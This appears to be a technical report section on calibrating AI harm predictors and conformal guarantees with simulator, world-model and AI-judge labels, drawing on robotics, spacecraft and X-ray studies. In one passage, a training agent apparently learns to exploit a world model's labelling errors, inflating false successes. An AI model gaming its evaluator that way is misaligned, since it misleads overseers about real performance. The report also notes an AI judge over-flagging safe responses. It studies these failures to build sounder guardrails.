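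Even without a measured distance, recalibrating on simulated labels can bring a model closer to reality. Take a group of actions that all have the same predicted harm probability m. Let s be their harm rate in the simulator and r their harm rate in reality. The model's error splits into two parts:

m − r = (m − s) + (s − r)

Calibration on simulated labels can detect only the model-to-simulator part of the error, m − s. Recalibration removes this part by changing the prediction from m to s, which leaves the simulator-to-reality error, s − r. *Calibratable Disambiguation Loss for Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning* (2025) finds a similar split for a classifier that learns from estimated labels. The classifier's calibration error is at most the gap between its confidence and the estimated labels, plus a term for how badly those labels approximate the truth, and training can reduce only the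 gap.

Recalibration therefore helps exactly when the simulator is closer to reality than the model was. Suppose the model predicts 2%, the simulator gives 7% and the real rate is 8%. Recalibration raises the prediction to 7% without using any real labels, which cuts the error from six percentage points to one. A guardrail with a 5% limit then blocks actions it would have allowed before, which makes the system safer.

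Now suppose the model predicts 7%, the simulator gives 2% and the real rate is again 8%. The model is five points above the simulator, and the simulator is six points below the real rate. These errors nearly cancel, so the prediction is off by only one point. Recalibration removes the five-point error and leaves the six-point one. The prediction falls to 2%, and the guardrail starts allowing actions that cause harm 8% of the time, but the measured calibration error drops from five points to zero, so the developer's report shows an improvement.

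The developer cannot tell from the generated labels which of these situations they are in. Calibrating to these labels is more likely to make the model worse when it is already good. If the real harm rate is 8%, a model that predicts 2% benefits from any simulator with a harm rate between 2% and 14%, while a model that predicts 7% benefits only if the simulator's rate is between 7% and 9%. A simulator that improves a crude early model can therefore reduce the accuracy of a later model that has learned from real incidents.

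An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if its errors are consistent and a few real trials can measure them. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that for SureSim, a method that combines simulated results with paired real ones, the best simulator is the one whose difference from reality varies least between trials. A simulator that always understated the harm rate by six percentage points would suit SureSim well, but anyone who used its labels uncorrected would still get the wrong threshold or probability.

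### How to state the guarantee

A correct statement of the guarantee names the generator and the conditions required for the result to hold in reality. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), which evaluates AI systems on simulated scenarios, requires developers to report the simulator's assumed dynamics, how they calibrated it, and how sensitive the results are to its main parameters. If calibration is weak, the paper treats the results as bounds under stated assumptions and makes no claim about real-world frequencies.

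For a predicted probability, a plain statement is enough: "Among actions that the model rated near 2%, harm occurred in about 2% of runs in this simulator." For a conformal guarantee, a developer can fill in the following template:

> For cases drawn from [source of cases] and run in [simulator, version and settings], the prediction set contains the simulated outcome with probability at least [1 − α]. Harm is defined by [rule or judge]. In [deployment setting], the prediction set contains the real outcome with probability at least [1 − α − δ] if the total variation distance between simulated and real scores is at most [δ]. The evidence for this limit on the distance is [real data, or "none"].

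## How much coverage is lost on real data, and how much can be recovered without real labels

The most direct evidence about the gap between simulated and real scores comes from researchers who calibrate on generated labels and then check the result against real ones. The models in the studies below interpret images or measurements, and none predicts harm from an action. But most of the studies use the same conformal procedure, and its threshold can be wrong in the same way.

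### Two tests on spacecraft photographs

A spacecraft approaching a satellite to repair it needs to know the satellite's pose (its position and orientation). SPEED+ is a public dataset for testing whether models that estimate pose from images still work outside a simulator. It contains about 60,000 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 photographs of a physical mock-up, each labeled with its true pose. The 6,740 Lightbox photographs show the mock-up in diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from Earth. The 2,791 Sunlamp photographs show it under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight and causes glare and hard shadows.

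The rendering software uses a fast, approximate formula for how light reflects off metal and foil. The rendered images and the photographs have similar distributions of distances and poses, so they differ only in appearance. The gap between simulated and real data is usually wider for a world model, because its simulator can also mispredict what happens next.

In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Nikolay Dolgov trained pose estimators on 28,000 rendered images and calibrated them on another 1,000, with a coverage target of 90%. The orientation score was the angle between the predicted and true orientations, so each prediction set was a cone around the estimate. Coverage was close to 90% on 1,000 fresh rendered images. For the more accurate estimators, the cones contained the true orientation in 21–38% of the Lightbox photographs and 9–15% of the Sunlamp photographs.

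Those cones had half-angles of about 30°. To reach 90% coverage, they would have to be 3.8 to 5.5 times as wide on Lightbox and 4.9 to 6.1 times as wide on Sunlamp. The position regions would have to grow even more, by factors of 5.1 to 7.9 on Lightbox and 9.2 to 13.4 on Sunlamp. A cone wide enough for Sunlamp would contain about 78% of all possible orientations, so a navigator would learn almost nothing from it, even though the 90% guarantee would be correct.

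The less accurate estimators had better coverage. Dolgov trained only their final layers and kept the other layers as pretrained on ordinary photographs. Their cones spanned 42–56% of all orientations in simulation, and contained the true orientation in 64–76% of Lightbox cases and 53–71% of Sunlamp cases. Training one more stage of the network cut the average orientation error from 59° to 18° on rendered images, but only from 114° to 88° on Sunlamp. The threshold that sets the width of the cones depends on the errors on rendered images, so it shrank much more than the real errors did. Improving a model in a simulator can therefore make a guarantee calibrated there less accurate on real data.

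An average error of 88° is too large for navigation, and Dolgov describes the estimators as a diagnostic baseline. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, by Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, tests a much more accurate estimator on the same photographs. Its network locates 11 known points on the spacecraft. The conformal step draws a disk around each point, with a larger radius where the network is less confident. The prediction set contains every pose that would put all 11 points inside their disks.

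With a 90% target, calibration on rendered images gave the coverage already mentioned, 80.4% on Lightbox and 66.0% on Sunlamp. With a 70% target, coverage was 10.4% on Lightbox and 1.5% on Sunlamp. With a 95% target, it was 96.6% and 96.8%, so no coverage was lost. Most real scores apparently lie between the 70% and 95% thresholds.

The coverage lost at one target is therefore a poor guide to the loss at another. The total variation bound does not help much either. Coverage fell from 70% to 1.5%, so the total variation distance between the rendered and Sunlamp scores is at least 0.68. With that distance, the bound guarantees at most 27% coverage at the 95% target, where actual coverage was 96.8%.

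The two studies also found very different coverage on Sunlamp at the same target, 9–15% in one and 66% in the other, although both used the same rendering software and photographs. The loss depends on the model and the score as well as the simulator, so a developer who changes any of them has to measure the loss again.

### Silent failures and empty sets

The operator can only sometimes tell when a prediction set misses the true pose. If no single pose puts all 11 points inside their disks, the set is empty, which the operator can see, and the spacecraft can stop its approach. In other cases, the set contains some poses but not the true one. Chenni and colleagues call this a silent failure, since nothing in the output shows that the set is wrong.

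With a 90% target, calibration on rendered images caused silent failures in 8.0% of Lightbox cases and 18.1% of Sunlamp cases. With an 80% target, both figures were above 40%. With a 70% target, Sunlamp coverage was only 1.5%, but silent failures fell to 26.0% because 72.4% of the sets were empty. The system was less dangerous but nearly useless, and coverage alone would not show either change clearly.

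A guardrail for software patches can miss in both ways. In a silent failure, the set contains only "no harm", but the patch causes an outage. The set is empty when both outcomes score above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, for example, the earlier patch rated at a 40% chance of harm gets an empty set because its outcomes score 0.40 and 0.60. A guardrail should block the patch in that case, but software that only checks whether the set contains "harm" would let it through.

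### Crystal energies before and after recalibration

Coverage also fell in a study of powder X-ray diffraction, a technique that identifies a crystal from the angles at which it scatters X-rays. In *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that derives a crystal structure from a measured pattern and predicts the structure's formation energy, a measure of its stability. They calibrated a 90% interval on structures from a database, with a half-width of 89.8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. The interval contained the reference energy for only 54.6% of 97 structures derived from real measurements.

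Recalibrating on 49 structures from real measurements increased the half-width to 154.6 meV per atom. Coverage was 91.8% when each structure was tested against a threshold computed from the other 48.

Wang and colleagues point out that the rise from 54.6% to 91.8% overstates what recalibration achieved. The first figure comes from 97 structures, 33 of which failed quality checks, and the second from 49 that all passed. Among the 64 of the 97 that passed, the database calibration covered 78.1%. A separate set of 127 structures gives a fairer comparison because the researchers scored all of them with both calibrations. Coverage there was 81.1% with the database calibration and 95.3% with the real one, which was wider than necessary.

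The reference energies come from density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical calculation, so in this report they count as generated labels, although the structures they are attached to come from real measurements. The study therefore shows what happens when the cases become realistic, but does not test the intervals against energies measured in a laboratory.

### A calibration error that fell because the model abstained

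In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) tested two models that help search-and-rescue robots recognise terrain. They used rendered images of a disaster arena and photographs of a physical version of the same arena. One model, based on the YOLO family of image-recognition networks, assigns pixels to classes such as grass or wood and leaves a pixel unlabelled when its confidence is too low. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.448 on the rendered images to 0.035 on the photographs, which suggests it was better calibrated on the real images.

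However, the model labelled only 1.0% of the pixels in the photographs, compared with 6.0% in the rendered images. The calibration error for the photographs was measured only on that 1.0%, where the model's confidence was close to 100% and 98.5% of its labels were correct. A guardrail that estimates risk only for familiar actions could look well calibrated for the same reason, so a calibration figure should always come with the share of cases in which the model gave an answer.

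The study also found that a correction fitted in simulation did not improve the YOLO model's calibration on real images. Temperature scaling more than halved the calibration error on rendered images but raised it from 0.035 to 0.642 on the photographs, because it lowered the confidence of predictions that were nearly always right.

The transfer worked for the other model, a terrain classifier. Argüello Ron and colleagues used isotonic regression, which adjusts probabilities to match observed frequencies without reversing their order. Fitting it on rendered images cut the error on the photographs from 0.403 to 0.071. Before correction, the classifier was overconfident by about the same amount on rendered images (0.385) as on photographs (0.403), so simulated labels could reveal nearly all of its error. The researchers needed real labels to find out which model the transfer had worked for,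 and their test images, 52 rendered and 72 real, came from only one arena.

### Translating the images and keeping the labels

A developer without real labels may still have plenty of real images. Chenni and colleagues use such images to make the calibration set more realistic:

1. Train an image translator on rendered images and unlabelled photographs, so that it learns to give a rendered image the appearance of a photograph.
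2. Translate the rendered calibration images.
3. Run the unchanged pose estimator on the translated images and compute the scores with the original pose labels.
4. Set the threshold from these scores in the usual way.

They trained a separate translator for each set of photographs and compared two designs. CycleGAN translates the whole image and learns from unpaired examples, so it doesn't need photographs of the exact scenes that the software rendered. DUNIT translates the spacecraft separately from the background. Coverage with the two designs never differed by more than half a percentage point. The table shows the results with CycleGAN. The uncovered cases that were not silent failures had empty sets.

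| Photographs | Target | Coverage, rendered calibration | Silent failures, rendered calibration | Coverage, translated calibration | Silent failures, translated calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 90% | 80.4% | 8.0% | 93.6% | 2.9% |
| Lightbox | 80% | 31.2% | 41.3% | 92.8% | 2.2% |
| Lightbox | 70% | 10.4% | 43.5% | 92.1% | 1.3% |
| Sunlamp | 90% | 66.0% | 18.1% | 92.9% | 2.9% |
| Sunlamp | 80% | 10.6% | 40.9% | 91.3% | 2.6% |
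| Sunlamp | 70% | 1.5% | 26.0% | 87.9% | 3.1% |

The method reduced silent failures from as much as 43.5% to at most 3.3% across both translators and these three targets, without using real labels.

The drawback is that the sets are larger. With a 90% target, the median radius of the disks in two example photographs rose from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The system's single pose estimate, an average over the set, also got worse, with its median position error on Lightbox rising from 2.6 cm to 11.8 cm.

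Coverage also stopped following the target. On Lightbox, a 70% target gave 92% coverage. Chenni and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a moderate α, since at a 70% target the average pose was about as accurate as with the rendered calibration. But they knew from real labels that the 70% setting covered about 90%, and an operator without such labels could not rely on this extra coverage.

At a 95% target, translating the rendered images with CycleGAN before calibration did slight harm, which no one could have predicted from the rendered images alone. Coverage fell just below the target, to 94.5% on Lightbox and 93.7% on Sunlamp, whereas calibration on the untranslated images had exceeded it.

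The test conditions were also favourable. The translators learned from photographs in the same two sets that supplied the test cases, whereas a real mission may encounter lighting that no earlier photograph shows. The photographs came from a laboratory, not from orbit. There is also no formal guarantee, because the distance between translated and real scores is unknown.

The method works because a pose label describes geometry, so it stays correct under new textures and lighting as long as the translator does not move any part of the spacecraft. Few harm labels have this property. Suppose a developer translates simulated video of a robot arm into realistic factory footage. A label for something visible in the frame, such as whether the gripper is inside a marked zone, stays correct. But the label "the arm collides within two seconds" depends on the simulator's friction and masses. If those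 are wrong, the translated video will look realistic but show the wrong outcome. For a software patch, a developer could rewrite a test server's log in the style of a live one, but the rewritten log would not show an outage that only live traffic can cause.

Unlabelled images recover less coverage when they are used to improve the model but not the threshold. Dolgov used unlabelled photographs to update some of the averages the network uses to normalise its inputs. The average orientation error fell by about 5° on Lightbox and 9° on Sunlamp, but coverage reached only 24–40% on Lightbox and 11–20% on Sunlamp because the threshold was still based on the model's errors on rendered images.

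A repair also has to target the right difference between simulation and reality. Wang and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from X-ray patterns. It worked well on artificially degraded patterns, but that was no evidence that noise was the problem in real ones. On 25 real patterns, the median correlation with the best-matching simulated pattern barely changed, from 0.318 to 0.315. Correcting a small shift in peak positions raised it to 0.504 on the same patterns.

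### Weighting the simulated cases

Weighted conformal prediction keeps the simulated cases as they are but lets some of them count for more. It works under covariate shift, where only the mix of cases changes. Each case x gets a weight w(x), the likelihood ratio, which is how common such cases are in deployment divided by how common they are in the calibration set. The procedure has three steps:

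1. Compute the weight of every calibration case and of the new case.
2. Treat the new case's score as infinite, since its outcome is unknown, and divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Go through the scores from lowest to highest, adding up the weights, and use as the threshold the first score at which the total reaches 1 − α.

Suppose 20% of 1,000 simulated patches change a database, compared with 60% of patches in deployment. Each simulated database patch then has weight 3, and each of the others has weight 0.5. This weighting correctly shifts the threshold towards the scores of database patches, but the uneven weights make the threshold less precise, roughly as if there were 500 labels instead of 1,000.

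Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this procedure restores the coverage guarantee. *KMM-CP* (2026) restates the theorem with its two main conditions. Outcomes must depend on inputs in the same way in calibration and deployment, and every kind of case that occurs in deployment must also be possible in the calibration data. The theorem also assumes that the weights are known, but in practice developers have to estimate them, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes.

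Weights are hardest to estimate for kinds of cases that are common in deployment but rare in the simulator. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) warns that weighting can fail badly on such cases, and proposes capping the weights and slightly raising the target coverage. Even correct weights can produce useless prediction sets. If the 1,000 simulated patches have a total weight of 1,000 and α is 0.05, any new patch with a weight above about 53 gets an infinite threshold, so its set contains both outcomes. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), which studies a model for designing microfluidic devices, predicted before its experiments that weighting would correct for one type of shift only by producing infinite intervals.

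Simulated and real images often do not overlap enough for weighting to work. Argüello Ron and colleagues trained a classifier to tell their rendered images from their photographs using only simple colour statistics. Given a random photograph and a random rendered image, it rated the photograph as more likely to be real 99.9% of the time. When the sets are this easy to separate, almost no simulated image resembles a real one closely enough to be given more weight. Dolgov expects the same problem on SPEED+. Weighting by pose instead of appearance would not help there, because the simulated and real poses are already distributed alike, so every weight would be close to 1.

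The condition on outcomes is an even greater obstacle for harm labels, because it assumes that the simulator's harm rates are correct. If a developer runs exactly the same patches in the simulator and in reality, all the weights equal 1 and the threshold stays the same, however wrong the simulated outcomes are. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which a model answers the same questions in calibration and testing but faces pressure from its peers' answers during testing. Weighting by question gave exactly the same coverage as no weighting.

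Weighting is more suitable when the labels are sound and only the mix of cases is wrong, such as when using real outcomes from last year's patches to calibrate for a year with more database changes.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold after each prediction, based on whether the last prediction set contained the true label. In the search-and-rescue study, it kept coverage within one percentage point of every target. But it needs the real label soon after each prediction, so it can't make up for missing labels.

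### Widening the sets by an assumed gap

A developer can also enlarge the sets to allow for an assumed gap between simulated and real scores. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap with two numbers, ε and ρ. Real scores may differ from simulated ones by up to ε, except for a share ρ of real cases, which may have any score. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the result to safe planning, computes the threshold by taking the quantile of the simulated scores at level 1 − α + ρ instead of 1 − α, then adding ε. With a 90% target, ρ = 0.04 and ε = 0.2, the threshold is the 94% quantile plus 0.2. The allowance for a known total variation distance, described earlier, is the special case in which ε is zero.

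Dolgov's photographs would have required very large allowances. Sunlamp coverage was at most 15% at a 90% target, so the distance between the scores was at least 0.75. With ρ alone, the sets would have contained every orientation unless the target was below 25%. With ε alone, the developer would have had to add about 130° to a cone of about 30°.

Widening is particularly crude when the only outcomes are "harm" and "no harm". In the earlier example, a model rates each of 10,000 actions as 2% likely to cause harm, but 8% of them do. The distance ρ between the simulated and real scores is 0.06, which is more than the α of 0.05, so the level 1 − α + ρ exceeds 1 and every set contains both outcomes. The guarantee holds, but a guardrail that requires sets to exclude harm would block all 10,000 actions.

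Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, widen their intervals by assuming a limit on an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the total variation distance. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the same approach for handling the sim-to-real gap. As Aolaritei and colleagues point out, f-divergences can describe only changes in how likely the outcomes in the calibration data are. A hazard that the simulator cannot produce therefore violates the assumption, whatever limit the developer chooses. The method of Aolaritei and colleagues allows for new hazards, as long as these affect at most a share ρ of the cases.

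Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is often unknown in advance and acts as a tuning parameter. They tested their method in a drone-swarm simulator, so the results do not show what limit would suit real flights.

Experience with similar systems may not be enough to set a limit on the gap either. In a 2019 competition on SPEED, the predecessor of SPEED+, the pose errors of the ten best entries were between 2.7 and 40 times as large on photographs as on rendered images, according to figures that Dolgov compiled, even though all ten faced the same simulator and mock-up. That record could support widely different safety margins. Without better evidence, a developer can at least report the size of the sets under several assumed gaps, so that the operator can see how large a gap would make the sets useless.

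## Labels produced by learned world models and AI judges

The simulated labels for the spacecraft images were at least correct for the images themselves, because a rendering program knows the pose of the spacecraft it draws. A common method in robotics lacks even that record. Real trials of a policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions, are slow and expensive. Developers therefore run the policy inside a video world model and have a judge decide whether the imagined attempt succeeded:

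1. The developer gives the world model real camera images of the starting scene.
2. The policy looks at the images and chooses a short sequence of actions.
3. The world model generates video of what those actions would do.
4. The policy looks at the generated video and chooses its next actions. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the attempt ends.
5. A person or an AI judge watches the whole video, called a rollout, and records success or failure.

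In a simpler version, the world model receives a sequence of actions recorded earlier, so the policy never reacts to generated video.

Errors enter in steps 3 and 5. If the gripper misses a cup, the world model may still show the cup rising with it. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this an interaction hallucination. Or the video may show the miss and the judge may overlook it. Suppose the world model shows a share m of real failures as successes, and the judge accepts a share a of the videos that show a failure and rejects a share b of those that show a success. The share of real failures labelled "success" is then m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a, or about 21% when m = 18% and a = b = 5%.

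### How errors grow during a rollout

*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) explains why long rollouts go wrong. The work starts from Ctrl-World, a video world model that generates a five-frame clip from six past frames. Those six frames are always real during training, but in a long rollout they soon all come from the model's own output, which has flaws the model wasn't trained to handle. An error in one clip therefore distorts the next, and within seconds a bowl can turn into a blob.

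A hallucinated grasp is harder to notice than a blob. Once the video shows the cup in the gripper, later frames show the gripper carrying it to the box, and the judge labels the rollout a success. If each round had an independent 1% chance of such an error, 55% of rollouts with 80 rounds would contain at least one. Most of the longer tasks in the ProWorld tests took more than 80 rounds.

A policy that reacts to the generated video can sometimes compensate for drift. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) compared a reacting policy with recorded actions on a robot that clears a table. On the task that the world model had trained on, the correlation between generated and real success rates was higher when the policy reacted (0.984) than with recorded actions (0.959). On a variant with the destinations swapped, which was not in the training data, the correlation was lower when the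 policy reacted (0.870) than with recorded actions (0.962).

Bardhan and colleagues reduced the drift by training Ctrl-World on its own rollouts and rewarding the continuations that looked most like the real recording. The new version produced better video in about 98% of paired comparisons. They then tested both versions on three tasks with three policies, with 5 real and 11 generated rollouts for each combination, and scored each rollout by how many steps of the task the robot completed. Both versions made the tasks easier than they were in reality, and the correlation between generated and real scores rose only from 0.796 to 0.822. Improving the video clearly did not remove the bias toward success, though five real rollouts per combination are too few to measure that bias precisely.

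### How often failures become successes

World models learn mostly from recordings of successful attempts, so their training data contains few missed grasps. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing models on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. All six followed the commanded actions less closely on the failed ones.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects success labels. They ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in the physics simulator RoboTwin 2.0, with two visual settings and 10 attempts per combination. They then gave the starting images and recorded actions from all 240 attempts to two world models, Ctrl-World and their own DreamTrue, which generated videos. People who did not know which model had made each video judged whether the task succeeded.

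Ctrl-World showed 26 of the 144 failures (18%) as successes. Its success rates followed the line 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the rate in the simulator, so a policy that succeeded 10% of the time in the simulator would have a rate of about 18% in Ctrl-World. The average error across the 24 combinations was 12.92 percentage points for Ctrl-World and 7.08 for DreamTrue.

DreamTrue's training includes altered versions of recorded movements, such as grasps that miss. No real video shows what these movements would have done, so an AI judge scores the generated video for visible defects. Of 144 attempts that failed in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, DreamTrue's videos showed only 12 as successes. This result may not carry over to a factory, because DreamTrue had also trained on recordings from that simulator and the test did not compare its videos with a real robot.

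Wang and colleagues used real robots as the reference, for three policies on four tasks. They trained their world model with and without failures staged in a physics simulator. To stage a failure, they shifted the arm during a successful grasp so that it missed. The table shows the success rates that the fitted lines in the two papers imply.

| World model | Reference | Correlation | Credited at a true 10% | Credited at a true 50% | Credited at a true 90% |
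|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | Simulator | 0.86 | 18% | 55% | 91% |
| DreamTrue | Simulator | 0.96 | 9% | 51% | 92% |
| ProWorld without staged failures | Real robots | 0.93 | 26% | 56% | 87% |
| ProWorld with staged failures | Real robots | 0.95 | 19% | 52% | 84% |

The staged failures raised ProWorld's correlation only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95, but they lowered the success rate credited to a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time by about seven percentage points. The credited rate was still almost double the real one.

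Tu and colleagues also compared their own world model, HF-WM, with real robots. They took six policies from a public leaderboard and 90 real sessions for each, generated video from the recorded actions, and had GPT-5 judge success. The correlation with real success rates was 0.983 and the average error was 2.41 percentage points, or about two sessions in 90. This shows that a world model and an AI judge can together estimate success rates accurately. But the comparison uses totals, in which a false success and a false failure cancel out. The policies also never had to react to generated video, so the test left out one way errors compound.

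### Why a high correlation is not enough

Papers in this field usually report the correlation across policies first. Adding a constant to every generated success rate, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the Pearson correlation, so it does not measure the evaluator's "absolute calibration", although Tseng and colleagues write that it does.

Suppose three policies drop what they carry in 4%, 8% and 12% of attempts, but the generated labels give rates of 2%, 4% and 6%. The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is right, so a developer can still choose the policy that drops the least. But an operator with a 5% limit on drops would accept the second policy, whose true rate is 8%.

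The choice of data points can also raise the correlation. Tseng and colleagues scored seven policies on three criteria: whether the robot chose the right object and destination, whether it lifted the object, and whether it placed it correctly. They reported a correlation of 0.929 over the 21 pairs of policy and criterion. The criteria differ in difficulty, with average real success rates of about 80%, 50% and 23%. An evaluator that gave every policy the same three averages would reach a correlation of 0.76.

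Individual rollouts agreed much less well. Tseng and colleagues sorted each attempt into one of four categories: no failure, or a failure on one of the three criteria. When the policy reacted to generated video, the rollout fell into the same category as the matching real attempt in 56% of cases on average, and in 53% of cases where the real attempt succeeded. Perfect agreement is not expected, because two real attempts from the same starting position can also end differently. But a calibration set pairs each prediction with its own label, and those labels can be wrong even when the average is correct.

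Even the ranking depends on the test. Ctrl-World's correlation was 0.86 in the DreamTrue study and about 0.80 in the study by Bardhan and colleagues, but only 0.33 against the real robots in the ProWorld study. A developer therefore cannot use a world model's published correlation as evidence about a different robot and set of tasks.

### Effects on a calibration set

Suppose a robot carries glassware, and dropping a glass counts as harm. A predictor correctly gives a group of movements a 6% chance of harm. The developer checks it against a video world model that misses 18% of drops, as Ctrl-World missed 18% of failures, and never shows a drop that wouldn't happen. The generated labels show harm in 4.9% of cases. Recalibration lowers the correct 6% to 4.9%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit starts to allow these movements.

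These labelling errors also affect conformal prediction. To guarantee 95% coverage of harmful cases, the developer sets a threshold using the cases labelled "harm", which now include only the drops that the world model showed, and these may be the obvious ones. If the predictor also gives a low risk to every hidden drop, its prediction sets could miss all of them. Real coverage of harmful cases would then be about 78%, which is 95% of the 82% that the world model showed. In the extreme case, the video model is also the predictor under test, and its labels hide its own errors, as with the self-generated labels described earlier.

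Harm probabilities come out too low only if missed harms outnumber safe cases mislabeled as harmful. The rarer harm is, the more safe cases there are to mislabel. DreamTrue's overall success rate was only 0.42 percentage points too high because 12 false successes and 11 false failures almost cancelled out, but 60% of the attempts in that test were failures. If the same error rates applied to a policy that fails 2% of the time, the generated labels would show failure in about 13% of attempts. Similarly, on ProWorld's fitted line, a policy that really fails 10% of the time appears to fail 16% of the time.

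Overstated risk is safer than understated risk, but a guardrail calibrated on labels that overstate risk would block many harmless actions. It is also doubtful whether error rates for failed tasks apply to harm. A world model can easily show a robot putting a block in the wrong place, but one trained on few examples of breaking glass probably seldom shows a breakage that would not happen. A developer needs both error rates for the specific harm, measured on cases like those in deployment.

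### Errors of AI judges

HF-WM's results measure the world model and GPT-5 together, so they do not show how often GPT-5 misjudged a video. In the language-model test described earlier, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 41% of safe responses as unsafe. That task was very different, but the result shows why a judge needs its own test against human labels. The test should report false alarms and misses separately, because a single accuracy figure does not show which error the judge makes more often.

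Li and colleagues report that, on 4,893 held-out clips, the judge that helped train DreamTrue agreed with human annotators on 97% of clips about defects in the robot's body, 79% about defects in objects, and 83% about implausible contact between the robot and objects. Contact matters more than defects in the robot's body for deciding whether a grasp succeeded.

This judge receives the video but not the commanded actions, so a clean grasp of a cup looks correct even if those actions should have made the robot miss. When Tu and colleagues trained the world model HF-WM against a judge of this kind, rewarding only physical plausibility, it tended to produce nearly motionless scenes or plausible movements that contradicted the commands. They had to add a second reward for following the actions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the camera's view is blocked, their judge may reward interactions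 that look plausible but are physically wrong.

A model trained on a judge's scores learns the judge's errors, so the same judge should not also label the calibration set. Tu and colleagues used Gemini to score plausibility in training and GPT-5 to evaluate success. This is better than using one judge for both, although two AI judges may still make some of the same errors.

### Can a world model filter out its own bad rollouts?

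A natural reply is that a world model could detect its own bad rollouts and discard them. SC3-Eval does this with a forward-inverse check. One network learns both to generate video from actions (the forward direction) and to infer the actions from video (the inverse direction). In each round, the check works as follows:

1. The policy chooses a sequence of actions, a₁ to aₗ.
2. The network generates the video that should result.
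3. The same network looks at this video and infers which actions it shows, â₁ to âₗ.
4. The system computes the average distance between chosen and inferred actions, U = (1/l) Σ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖.
5. If U exceeds a limit, the system stops the rollout.

The check detects video in which the robot no longer moves as commanded, for example because the arm has drifted or the scene has dissolved. With a limit of 0.02, it stopped about 5% of rollouts and raised the overall correlation from 0.871 to 0.929, a clear gain for ranking policies.

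U cannot be relied on to catch an outcome that is wrong but consistent with the commands. Each action in SC3-Eval consists of seven numbers, three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for how far the gripper opens, and none of them gives the cup's position. If the arm moves exactly as commanded and the missed cup rises with it, the network can infer the actions correctly and U stays low. The gripper's opening might reveal the miss, but only if the network has learned how a gripper looks when it closes on nothing. The forward and inverse directions also share weights and training recordings, so both can be wrong in the same way about what happens after a miss. Tseng and colleagues describe U as a reliability indicator, not a calibrated probability of error.

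Filtering can also introduce errors. When Tseng and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.01, the system stopped about 10% of rollouts, and the correlation on the familiar task fell from 0.984 to 0.941. They attribute the drop to rollouts that would have continued correctly and succeeded, but counted as failures because the system stopped them. Discarding the stopped rollouts would not be safe either. They probably contain more unusual movements, for which the developer most needs labels, and the remaining cases would no longer be exchangeable with those in deployment.

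### Finding false successes with a few real checks

The alternative is to repeat some of the imagined attempts for real. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale for a language model that learns to shop online. The world model is another language model, which predicts the web pages and whether the purchase meets every requirement. Because the shop is a benchmark program, the researchers could replay the same clicks there and see the true result without buying anything.

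The researchers replayed 9,216 attempts from nine stages of training. Between 4.4% and 14.0% of the labels were wrong, and false successes were 2.9 to 10.9 times as common as false failures. In one training run inside the world model, false successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. The shopping agent had apparently learned to exploit the world model's mistakes. An error rate measured early in training can therefore be far lower than the rate for the final agent. Which type of error is more common also depends on the task. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the researchers found 97 false failures and 45 false successes.

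Replaying every attempt would remove the benefit of using a world model, so Mao and colleagues developed a way to choose which ones to replay. The agent makes a group of eight attempts at each task and learns by comparing them. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are all zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. A simple text classifier estimates the chance that each attempt would really succeed. The method uses these estimates to calculate how much a real check is expected to change each group's advantages, then replays the 4 groups out of 16 with the largest expected change.

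With the same partly trained agent as the starting point, these checks led to a success rate of 61.0% on 200 test tasks, compared with 53.5% for the same number of random checks. In a comparison that the researchers had fixed in advance, on 500 other tasks and with a different training method, the gain was only two percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 5.4). Selecting the checks also requires extra data. The classifier learned from 13,248 replayed attempts, although a version with 1,024 worked too.

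This rule is unsuitable for choosing calibration checks. If the world model labels all eight attempts in a group as successes and all eight really fail, correcting the labels leaves every advantage at zero. The rule then gives no reason to check the group, although for calibration it contains eight missed failures. In one set of tool-use tasks, an AI judge and a program that checks results disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 labels, yet the advantages in 139 of the 144 groups were zero under both sets of labels. The disagreement hardly mattered for this kind of training, but switching from one set of labels to the other would reverse nearly every label in a calibration set.

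To find hidden harms, a developer should check the "no harm" labels that seem most likely to be wrong. But these checks cannot give the error rate for the whole set. If 20 of the 50 most suspicious labels out of 1,000 prove wrong, the error rate among the other 950 is still unknown. Estimating it requires a random sample of paired trials, in which the same case is run both in reality and in the world model. Real checks are also limited to actions that someone can safely repeat, such as a purchase in a benchmark shop.

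## Testing a simulator before using its labels

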